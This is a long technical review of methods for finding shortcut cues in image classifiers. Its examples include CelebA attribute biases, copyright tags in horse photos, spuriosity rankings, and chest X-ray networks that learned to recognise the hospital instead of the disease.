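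Double chin is a poor example of this because few people in the data have one. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) found the label on 690 of 10,136 CelebA images (7%), so a network that always answered "no" would also have a low error rate. Lipstick is a better example because nearly half of the same images have that label. An error of 8.1% is therefore a good result, and someone looking only at test scores would have had no reason to worry.

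A later behavioural test suggests that worry was justified. Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, trained a newer type of network, ResNet-18, on CelebA. For each attribute, they divided the test images into four groups, according to whether the person had the attribute and whether they were labelled male or female. For three attributes that the internal scores had flagged, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 31.4% (lipstick), 21.3% (double chin) and 17.4% (heavy makeup).

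| Attribute | Place in the internal ranking (of 39) | Accuracy in the worst gender group |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 1 | 63.6% |
| Wearing lipstick | 2 | 31.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 3 | 17.4% |
| Double chin | 4 | 21.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 9 | 96.2% |
| Wearing necklace | 27 | 2.7% |
| Blond hair | 31 | 41.0% |
| Narrow eyes | 38 | 27.0% |

The agreement is poor further down the ranking. Across the 27 attributes that both papers rank, the rank correlation between a high bias score and a low worst-group accuracy is about 0.23, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Blond hair, which researchers now commonly use to demonstrate a gender shortcut, came 31st. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, a network can have shortcuts unrelated to gender, and some of the labels are unreliable. Wu and colleagues looked at faces cropped from CelebA and could not confirm the necklace in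 more than half of the images labelled as having one. Even so, the ranking seems more useful for its first few entries than as a general measure of which attributes will fail.

### Seventy deliberately biased networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on known biases that they planted in two datasets, CelebA and the SUN Attribute database, which has 14,000 photographs of scenes with labels such as "foliage" and "man-made". They picked ten random pairs of attributes from each dataset. For each pair, they removed a share τ of the images that had only one of the two attributes. With τ = 1, every remaining image had both attributes or neither, so the network could not learn which evidence belonged to which attribute. They trained 40 networks on CelebA, with τ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 30 on SUN, with τ at 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

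The fully biased data produced large divergences, which usually shrank as exceptions were added back. But the size of the data bias did not determine the size of the effect. For heavy makeup and pointy nose, a small bias produced a very large divergence. For male and oval face, the network kept the two attributes separate despite the bias. Vague labels alone do not explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about equally often on pointy noses (490 of 1,000 images) and oval faces (466).

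This is the paper's best argument for looking inside the network, because two equally skewed pairs look the same in label counts. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, likewise identifies which attributes correlate with a label and which of those the classifier uses.

None of the 70 networks had τ = 0, so the experiment does not give auditors a false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues also did not report how often these networks failed on images with only one of the two attributes, so it is unclear whether a large divergence meant a large loss of accuracy. They trained only one network per dataset, so some of the variation could be chance.

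### Compared with counting labels

Zhang and colleagues did measure failures for the two networks trained on the original data. If a network linked two attributes that people had judged unrelated, the researchers expected it to fail on images with only one of them. Of the two possible combinations, they called the one with fewer training images a failure mode. If that were lipstick without heavy makeup, they would measure how often the network recognised lipstick in all test images with lipstick, and how far that rate dropped in those without heavy makeup. They would do the same for the absence of heavy makeup and average the two drops.

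The competing method used only label counts. For each pair of attributes, it took the rarest combination as the failure mode. It ranked the pairs by entropy, which measures how evenly the images are spread over the combinations.

| Data | Failure modes | Drop in accuracy, internal method | Drop in accuracy, label counts | Accuracy in failure modes, internal method | Accuracy in failure modes, label counts |
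|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Top 5 | 33.6 points | 13.7 points | 40.2% | 60.4% |
| CelebA | Top 10 | 25.9 | 10.4 | 46.4% | 58.9% |
| CelebA | Top 25 | 17.8 | 8.5 | 49.2% | 59.8% |
| SUN | Top 40 | 29.7 | 27.5 | 39.0% | 35.9% |
| SUN | Top 50 | 26.9 | 23.7 | 38.9% | 35.6% |

The internal method was clearly better on CelebA, where the network did worse than chance on the method's top five failure modes. On SUN its advantage was 2 to 3 points, and the network was least accurate on the images found using label counts. The accuracy drop on those images was smaller only because accuracy on the corresponding ordinary images was lower too. Zhang and colleagues had judged only 146 pairs of SUN attributes, so the top 40 would be more than a quarter of them, and a list that long leaves little room for a better ranking to show an advantage.

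The label-count method was also a weak baseline. If one attribute appears in half of all images and an unrelated one appears in 2%, then 96% of the images with at least one of the two have only the common one. The entropy is therefore very low, although neither label helps to predict the other. If the paper's wording is literal, it selected the pairs with the highest entropies, which would be the most evenly spread. A measure of correlation between labels would have been a fairer baseline. The internal method also used several hundred human judgments, while the label-count method used none, so some of the 20-point advantage on CelebA may come from those judgments rather than from the activations.

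### Where the method applies

Zhang and colleagues used the activations of AlexNet's first convolutional layer because its high resolution shows where in the image a pattern lies. This layer detects little more than edges, so the cosine in effect compares which parts of the face two attributes depend on. That suits cropped faces, where the mouth is always in roughly the same place, better than scene photographs, where trees can be anywhere. This may be one reason for the weaker results on SUN. A shortcut that uses the correct part of the face, such as recognising lipstick by the shape of the lips, would be harder to notice.

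The method also needs two labelled attributes that share evidence. If a network recognised smiles by a studio backdrop and used the backdrop for nothing else, no pair of weight vectors would look suspicious. Unlike a linear probe, the method does not require anyone to suspect a particular bias beforehand, but someone has to judge the pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of attributes, so a classifier with 1,000 categories has almost 500,000.

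Some judgments about which attributes should be related are also hard to defend. Besides failure modes, Zhang and colleagues reported "blind spots", where the network lacked a relationship that people expected. Three of the five blind spots on CelebA were missing associations between being attractive and wearing earrings, a necktie or a necklace, which few users would want corrected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right answer is sometimes unclear, and suggest leaving out pairs that are related only indirectly, such as rosy cheeks and lipstick.

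Confirming the failure modes required labelled test images. Those images could also have been used to measure accuracy directly for every combination of two attributes, though CelebA has 3,120 such groups and some are too rare to measure. If the test images contain no exceptions, accuracy on the exceptions in the training data is not a reliable substitute, because the network may have memorised those examples.

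Even there, a behavioural test may now be possible. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, found that applying one fixed disturbance to the training images changes the network's prediction far more often for memorised exceptions than for other images. Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Giving the detected images more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Detection requires two runs of the network per image and no background labels.

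### Later methods

Nobody seems to have repeated the attribute-pair analysis on a modern network, but other researchers have pursued the same aim. In *InsideBias*, Serna, Peña and colleagues (2020) detected biased gender classifiers from their activations on only 15 images. Risser and colleagues describe work that predicts from a network's weights alone whether it is biased.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents the most closely related method. It splits a network's activations into about ten recurring patterns, or concepts, and uses gradients to find which concepts would have to appear or disappear to correct the network's mistakes. A concept that is regularly absent when the network fails to recognise a waterbird, and regularly present when it wrongly reports one, is probably a shortcut. The method doesn't require anyone to judge pairs of attributes,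 but it does need labelled images that the network gets wrong. On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the background, compared with 0.15 for the others. On CelebA, where the known shortcut for blond hair is gender, the average correlations with gender were only 0.16 and 0.12. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by up to 10.4 points, so they did affect the network's answers, whatever they represented. False alarms remain possible. In unbiased networks trained on coloured digits, no concept scored above 0.7, but the threshold for a warning is 0.55.

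Most other methods that avoid test images use generated images instead, so they are behavioural tests. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) searches an image generator for the change that most affects a classifier's answer without altering the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. A person then names the change from the resulting images. *DEXTER* (2025) has a language model describe the bias instead, and needs no training data.

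In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), Luo, Wang and colleagues let the user list suspected attributes in words. A generator then changes those attributes in images of faces, guided by CLIP, a model that links images and text. To test the method, they trained an age classifier on 20,000 faces in which bangs (hair over the forehead) always went with youth, plus 200 exceptions. Of the attributes they tried, bangs affected the classifier most. But they assume that CLIP is unbiased. If CLIP associates bangs with youth, the edited face may look younger in other ways too, and even an age classifier that doesn't rely on bangs would change its answer.

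## Copyright tags and other unsuspected cues in photo classifiers

The attribute-pair method can only find links between attributes that someone has labelled, so it misses cues in photographs that nobody has thought to label. In the best-known example, from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues' *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), a successful horse classifier relied on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Hans was reacting to the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

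### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. The other, a Fisher vector classifier, had an older design. It collects statistics about small edge patterns in the whole image and in seven parts of it, and a linear classifier then weighs them. Their average precision on some of the categories was:

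| Category | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Cow | 47.6 | 61.1 |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Dog | 42.3 | 76.2 |
| Mean of all 20 | 60.0 | 72.1 |

To find out what the classifiers relied on, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method. It starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

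Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive relevances of 4 and 2. The relevances of all the pixels therefore add up to the score.

The deep network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some pictures had a line of text naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, all from the same online collection of horse photographs. When researchers erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the picture as a horse.

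The benchmark score did not reveal the bias, since the two classifiers were almost equal on horses, even though four fifths of the horse pictures in the test set had no tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues later split the horse pictures by whether they had a tag, and found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised considerably more of the horses in tagged pictures. Anyone could have made this comparison earlier if the tags had been recorded, but nobody noticed them until the benchmark had been in use for almost a decade.

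The scores alone would not have been enough to identify the problem. The older classifier nearly matched the deep network on horses but was far behind on cows, sheep and dogs, which in hindsight was a hint. However, it also came within six points on cars, buses and trains, where the team reported no such tag.

### Clustering the heat maps

The team first noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which takes too long for a large dataset. They therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person can look at a few examples from each. It works as follows:

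1. Compute a heat map for every image in a category.
2. Shrink each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each square.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Look for separate groups among the linked maps.
5. Have a person inspect the groups.

Step 4 uses the matrix L = D − W, where W records which maps are linked and D records how many links each map has. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues close to zero, followed by a jump.

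SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures. The classifier relied on a horse and rider in one group, on showjumping hurdles in another, and on the copyright tag in the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures. Clustering the photographs themselves grouped them by scenery and colour and did not isolate the tag.

Because the team already knew about the tag, this result shows only that SpRAy can recover a known cue. Their finding about aeroplanes is better evidence, because they had inspected the deep network's heat maps by hand for all 20 categories and missed the cue that SpRAy then revealed. In a small group of aeroplane pictures, the maps highlighted the top and bottom edges. The network needs square images, so software had filled the space above and below wide photographs by repeating the outermost pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this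 produces smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the space with random noise lowered the aeroplane score, and adding plain bands to pictures of other objects raised it.

Aeroplanes were the network's second-best category, with an average precision of 88.1, so the benchmark score again didn't reveal the problem. The team also missed the cue with another of their checks, the ratio of average relevance outside the object to average relevance inside it. This ratio was low for aeroplanes because the network relied mostly on the aeroplane itself.

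SpRAy can miss a cue that affects almost every image in a category, because it works by separating images that the classifier handles differently. For example, the Fisher vector classifier relied on plain sky in the upper part of aeroplane pictures, but the eigenvalues gave little sign of this.

Some cues do not show up in heat maps. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that the maps can miss a classifier's reliance on an object's size, its position or the overall colour, and cannot highlight something that is absent. They instead generate a version of the image that changes the classifier's answer, and ask a person whether the relevant feature has changed. If a smile detector changes its answer when a copyright tag disappears but the mouth stays the same, the person can see the problem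 without having suspected the tag. This method tests the classifier's behaviour, and it depends on an image generator that can produce the revealing change.

### Explaining errors with another network's features

Heat maps show where a cue is, but someone still has to work out what it is. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) instead started from the internal features of a second network, which had undergone adversarial training. This means finding the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then training the network on the changed image. Features learned this way are easier for people to recognise in images altered to activate them strongly.

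Singla and colleagues examined the mistakes of an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For each category, they selected the 20 features of a second network that were most informative about these mistakes, then trained a small decision tree to predict the mistakes from those features. For example, a branch of the tree might show that errors are common when feature 1456 is weak. To identify this feature, a person looks at the images that activate it most, their heat maps, and versions altered to activate it further.

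The network relied too much on the buckle to recognize purses. It misclassified 31% of all purse pictures and 42% of those in which the buckle feature was weakly active. The published figures imply an error of about 21% for the remaining purses. For monasteries, weak activation of a greenery feature raised the error by 25 percentage points. When the network labeled a picture "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog, it was wrong 21% of the time, and 32% of the time when the dog-collar feature was weakly active. Singla and colleagues distinguish spurious features, such as greenery, from features that belong to the object but get too much weight, such as the buckle, and a person has to decide which kind each feature is.

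They tested this human step in two studies. In the first, crowd workers gave 5,971 assessments of 1,200 features. Their average ratings for ease and confidence were above the midpoint of the scale for more than 800 features. In the second, 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two sets of errors. All could describe the features for at least one set, and ten could for both. One noticed that a feature linked to seat belts seemed to respond to hair.

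These studies show that people can interpret the features, but not that the features cause the mistakes. For example, purses without a visible buckle may also be smaller in the picture or seen from an odd angle, which could explain the errors instead. Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational and leave causal tests to later work. The features come from a different network, so they are best understood as automatic labels for the images. The method is therefore a behavioural test that compares error rates between groups of images, which a second network labels instead of people.

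### Clusters of mistakes

*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) groups test images by their activations in the layer before the examined network's output, repeatedly merging the most similar images into larger clusters. It keeps clusters of 5 to 100 images on which the network's accuracy is less than two thirds of its overall accuracy. A person then examines these clusters alongside heat maps and a similar cluster that the network classifies well. The tool needs the correct answers for the test images but no labels for possible biases.

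On MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, one cluster contained pictures of screens that the network had labelled "cup", presumably because cups often stand next to screens in the training data. Another contained pictures of teddy bears labelled "bed". These explanations rest on the errors and the heat maps, and Krishnakumar and colleagues did not edit the images to confirm them.

One test used a known bias in CelebA, a dataset of faces. The training images were selected so that black hair often accompanied a smile. A smile detector trained on them had 93% accuracy, compared with 92% for one trained on the original data, so the bias was not visible in the overall score. In the worst clusters, the heat maps highlighted the area around the hair. One cluster showed people in hats, who are probably less likely to have the "black hair" label in CelebA.

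Some clusters will qualify by chance. Two mistakes are enough in a cluster of five, and a classifier with 92% accuracy makes at least two mistakes in about 5% of random groups of five. A cluster of ten needs four mistakes, and the same classifier makes at least four in about 0.6% of random groups of ten.

Krishnakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their tool finds only biases that lower test accuracy. It would have had difficulty with the horse tag. Pictures with the tag would have formed clusters that the classifier labeled accurately, and the tool discards such clusters. Horses without a tag might have formed clusters with low accuracy, but the person looking at them would have had to notice that the tag was missing.

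### Sorting images by their spurious cues

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, extended the work with adversarially trained features to all of ImageNet. For each of the 1,000 categories, they took the five features that contributed most to the adversarially trained network's score for that category. Crowd workers judged whether each feature showed the object itself, the background or a separate object. Earlier work had covered 232 categories. Labeling the remaining 3,840 category-feature pairs took about 19,000 judgments at 10 cents each, or roughly $1,900. Workers marked 630 of the 5,000 pairs as spurious, across 357 categories. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the category. For example, flowers are legitimate evidence for a daisy but spurious for a monarch butterfly.

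The activations of the spurious features then give every image a score:

spuriosity(x) = average over the category's spurious features i of (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here rᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i for image x, and μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation within the category. Sorting the otter images by this score puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other. The spurious gap is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-scoring validation images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest.

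All 89 models that Moayeri and colleagues tested were less accurate on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 points on average. These images were already in ImageNet's standard validation set, but as with the horse tags, nobody had identified them as exceptions. With ten images at each end, one image changes the accuracy by 10 points, so the gap for a single category and model is only a rough estimate. Still, the pattern was fairly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.69 between two models' gaps across categories.

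Low-scoring images could be harder for other reasons, so a gap does not prove the cue is responsible. Moayeri and colleagues also blurred, greyed out or scrambled the regions the features highlighted. For example, scrambling the books on a bookcase changed one network's prediction to "tobacco shop".

In 16% of the 357 categories the gap was negative, meaning that the supposed cue lowered accuracy. Accuracy on car wheels was 54 points lower when much of the car was visible. The models named the car instead, because its body is spurious evidence for "car wheel" but legitimate evidence for several types of car. Many such pictures show two objects, and in those cases the errors are partly due to the benchmark's single label.

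Besides the known gender shortcut in CelebA's hair colour labels, the method revealed a skin colour bias that researchers had apparently overlooked. Moayeri and colleagues found features for hair colour that responded to faces, and sorting the images by these features separated people by skin colour. They inferred that a classifier would probably fail on people with brown skin and blond hair.

The rankings depend on the features of one network, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings cover only some of the cues. Rankings are also hard to check because the correct order is usually unknown. *Sebra* (2025), a later ranking method, addresses this by using datasets with two known biases of different strength, which suggest what the order should be.

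### Cues in models trained without labels

Developers now often build a classifier on top of a foundation model, a large network trained to produce general-purpose representations, usually without category labels. Any shortcut in these representations can affect every classifier built on them. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such shortcuts with a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. These models don't predict a class that could be explained, so the method explains why two images have similar representations, Φ(x) and Φ(x′). It divides their similarity, Φ(x) · Φ(x′), among pairs of regions in the two images.

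Much of the similarity CLIP found between two pictures of garbage trucks came from a text logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from altered copies of images much as DINOv2 does, relied on the truck. All three models responded to the people in pictures of people holding fish, and hardly at all to the fish. To measure the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues trained simple classifiers for types of truck and fish on each model's representations. They then added the logo to every truck picture and kept only fish pictures with people, so that neither cue could help.

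| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo result is convincing because CLIP, the only model that had relied on the logo, was also the only one that lost much accuracy. When the team removed the internal features that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. The fish result is weaker. Pictures with people may simply be harder to classify, since the network trained with labels also lost 2 points and SimCLR lost only 1.6 points more than that. Barlow Twins' loss of 7.5 points is harder to explain this way.

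A medical version of CLIP treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because they had similar text on them. A classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of the two sources. That percentage comes from only 25 images.

Kauffmann and colleagues' most useful result for early warning concerns factory inspection. A simple detector compared each product photograph with pictures of faultless products. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. The attribution analysis showed that the detector relied partly on very fine pixel patterns in the background. They then shrank the photographs with a better method, which smooths out such patterns. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. The original test could not have revealed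 this because all its images had been resized with the old method. Blurring the input raised the F1 score under the new method to 0.93.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these cues more to the training method than to the data, while Moayeri and colleagues had concluded that the data matters more. The two findings are compatible. Most of the models Moayeri and colleagues studied had learned from the same ImageNet images, and the CLIP models, whose gaps correlated least with the rest, differed in both training data and objective.

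### Searching a network by description

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching a network's neurons by text. For each neuron, the tool finds the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, and averages their representations in a CLIP-type model to get a vector that stands for the neuron's meaning. The CLIP-type model represents text in the same space, so a user can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors are closest. Earlier researchers had found watermark neurons more or less by chance.

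To search by text, a user must already suspect a particular cue, but the tool also lists neurons that matter for a category and match none of the expected descriptions. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the unmatched neurons for "ox" included ones that responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. A person had to look at the images to identify these cues.

To check whether these cues affect the network's answer, Dreyer and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that contained cues but no ox. When a picture contained only one cue (a palm tree, an Indian person or a cart), the "ox" score was almost always lower than for real pictures of oxen (AUC above 0.98). When pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them. Each cue therefore contributes to the "ox" score but rarely causes a mistake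 on its own.

This matters for their wider audit of 26 other categories, where they found spurious or background features in every one, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". Because the audit flagged every category, a developer cannot tell from it which ones will fail without a follow-up test like the one for oxen. The CLIP-type model may also introduce errors. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP gives too much weight to text and faces, so a neuron whose example images contain either could get a misleading description.

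Recent work tries to automate the search for these cues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps how concepts inside a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, depend on one another. It then selects concepts that the network relies on to recognize a category but that would rarely appear with that category in an unbiased setting, though a person still has to decide what counts as unbiased. The examples include cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird".

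## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Medical datasets usually record which hospital an X-ray came from, whereas nobody had recorded which horse photographs carried a copyright tag. Hospitals use different scanners, settings and markers, and they treat different patients. If one hospital has many more cases of a disease than another, a network that recognises the hospital can predict the disease without using the lungs. The best-known examples are a study of pneumonia and a study of COVID-19. In both, researchers found the problem by testing on X-rays from elsewhere, then inspected networks to explain it. Counting the cases from each source would have revealed the risk before any training.

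### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of these, 112,120 came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, so staff used portable scanners. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

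The team trained one network on NIH's X-rays, one on Mount Sinai's and one on both. They tested all three on new patients from these two hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays, which they had kept out of training. They measured performance by AUC, which here is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

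| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled internal test and 0.815 in Indiana. The pooled figure is misleading, because the same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on NIH's. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that had supplied its training data, although people often cite the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 as an example of a model getting worse at a new hospital.

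The effect on screening would have been large. Zech and colleagues set the threshold for each test set so that the network would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, it wrongly flagged 29% of X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test set, 55% in the Mount Sinai set, and 77% in both the NIH and Indiana sets.

The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, which still excludes 0.931. For the networks trained at a single hospital, the differences between the internal score and the Indiana score were small enough to be due to chance.

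### What a count of cases would have shown

Suppose a model ignores the image and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH X-ray. Let p be the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and q the share of the other X-rays that do. The model ranks a pair correctly if the pneumonia X-ray is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, and it ties if both are from the same hospital. Its AUC is therefore

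p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2.

Mount Sinai had 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia X-rays (p = 0.915) and 27,881 of the other 138,648 (q = 0.201). The formula gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a model on the test patients.

The counts also help explain the 0.931. In about 73% of the pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. The network must have ranked at least 97% of these pairs correctly to reach 0.931 overall, given its scores within each hospital. It was far less accurate on pairs from the same hospital, where the hospital's identity could not help.

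Some of this advantage may not come from learning to recognise the hospital. The network trained only on Mount Sinai X-rays had no examples from which to learn how the two hospitals differed, but it also scored higher on the pooled test (0.862) than on either hospital separately. One possible reason is that Mount Sinai's patients were more seriously ill, so their X-rays looked more abnormal.

### Naming the hospital from the image

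The team trained another network to test whether it could identify the hospital from an X-ray, which is a form of dataset classification. It was correct for 99.95% of new X-rays from NIH (22,050 of 22,062), 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai (8,386 of 8,388) and 95.6% of those from Indiana.

They then made activation maps to locate the evidence. The network's last convolutional layer divides an X-ray into a grid of 7 × 7 regions. For each region, the team calculated a score for each hospital,

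Y = Σₖ BₖXₖ + B₀,

where Xₖ is the activation of feature k in that region, Bₖ is the weight of that feature for the hospital, and B₀ is a constant. The softmax function turned the three hospitals' scores into probabilities. In a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% probability. The corners gave especially strong evidence. They often contained a metal token that technicians use to mark the patient's left or right side, and its appearance differed between hospitals.

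Removing the tokens would therefore probably not have stopped the model from recognising the hospital. But the maps may exaggerate how much of the image contained evidence of the hospital, because in a deep network the activations for one region also depend on the surrounding parts of the image.

These maps come from the network that identified hospitals, so they show that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. Another network, tested on X-rays from Mount Sinai, distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they later looked through the images by hand.

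Pneumonia was somewhat more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could gain a little by using the department as a shortcut. The gain would be small because over 90% of these X-rays came from the wards, and the formula above gives an AUC of only 0.51 for sorting by department. Networks recognised the hospital and the department almost equally well, although the hospital was a very useful shortcut and the department was nearly useless. The usefulness of a shortcut therefore has to be calculated from the counts rather than inferred from the naming network's accuracy.

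### Changing only the prevalence

An experiment with five training sets gives better evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia. Zech and colleagues varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table below, the column for the hospital alone is calculated from the formula.

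| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, pooled internal test | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the hospital became more predictive, the internal score rose, whichever hospital had the extra cases, and the Indiana scores fell. Indiana had so few cases that each of its scores has a margin of error of about 0.09, so the evidence that the networks became worse at detecting pneumonia is weaker than the evidence that their internal scores became inflated.

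The experiment changed the training data and measured the outputs, without inspecting activations. It gives more convincing evidence than the activation maps do that the model used the hospital's identity to make predictions. It also suggests correcting this by selecting training data so that each hospital has the same proportion of cases.

Zech and colleagues report that they had no analysis plan fixed in advance. They first trained the pneumonia networks and tested them across hospitals, then planned the analysis of hospital recognition to understand the results. They added the model that sorts by hospital only after outside reviewers had commented. The internal inspection therefore gave no early warning. The most useful early check is the number of cases at each hospital, which appears in the paper's first table and requires no network. A score of 0.86 without looking at any images is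 a reason to distrust a pooled test, although the case counts cannot prove that a network will use the hospital.

### COVID-19 detectors

Two years later, many researchers made the same mistake in a more extreme form. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available early in the pandemic, so developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis. In the formula, p is 1 and q is 0, so sorting by source gives a perfect AUC of 1. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published their study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, in 2021.

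DeGrave and colleagues built their own detectors using the same methods as the published ones. The training data combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, with X-rays from the same NIH collection that Zech's team had used. The detectors did very well on new images from these sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

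The team then trained networks on the Spanish data, which they expected to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region and were published by a single research team. These networks also performed well on internal test data and badly on external data. This was predictable from the label counts. All the negative images came from one hospital, while the positive images came from several hospitals and a different period, so the source still completely determined the label.

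Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, independently found much the same thing, even though they had cropped their images to the lungs. A network trained on COVID-19 X-rays from Germany and pneumonia X-rays from NIH had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. An AUC so far below 0.5 means that the cues the network had learned tended to indicate the wrong disease. For a network trained on COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays that both came from Spain, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63.

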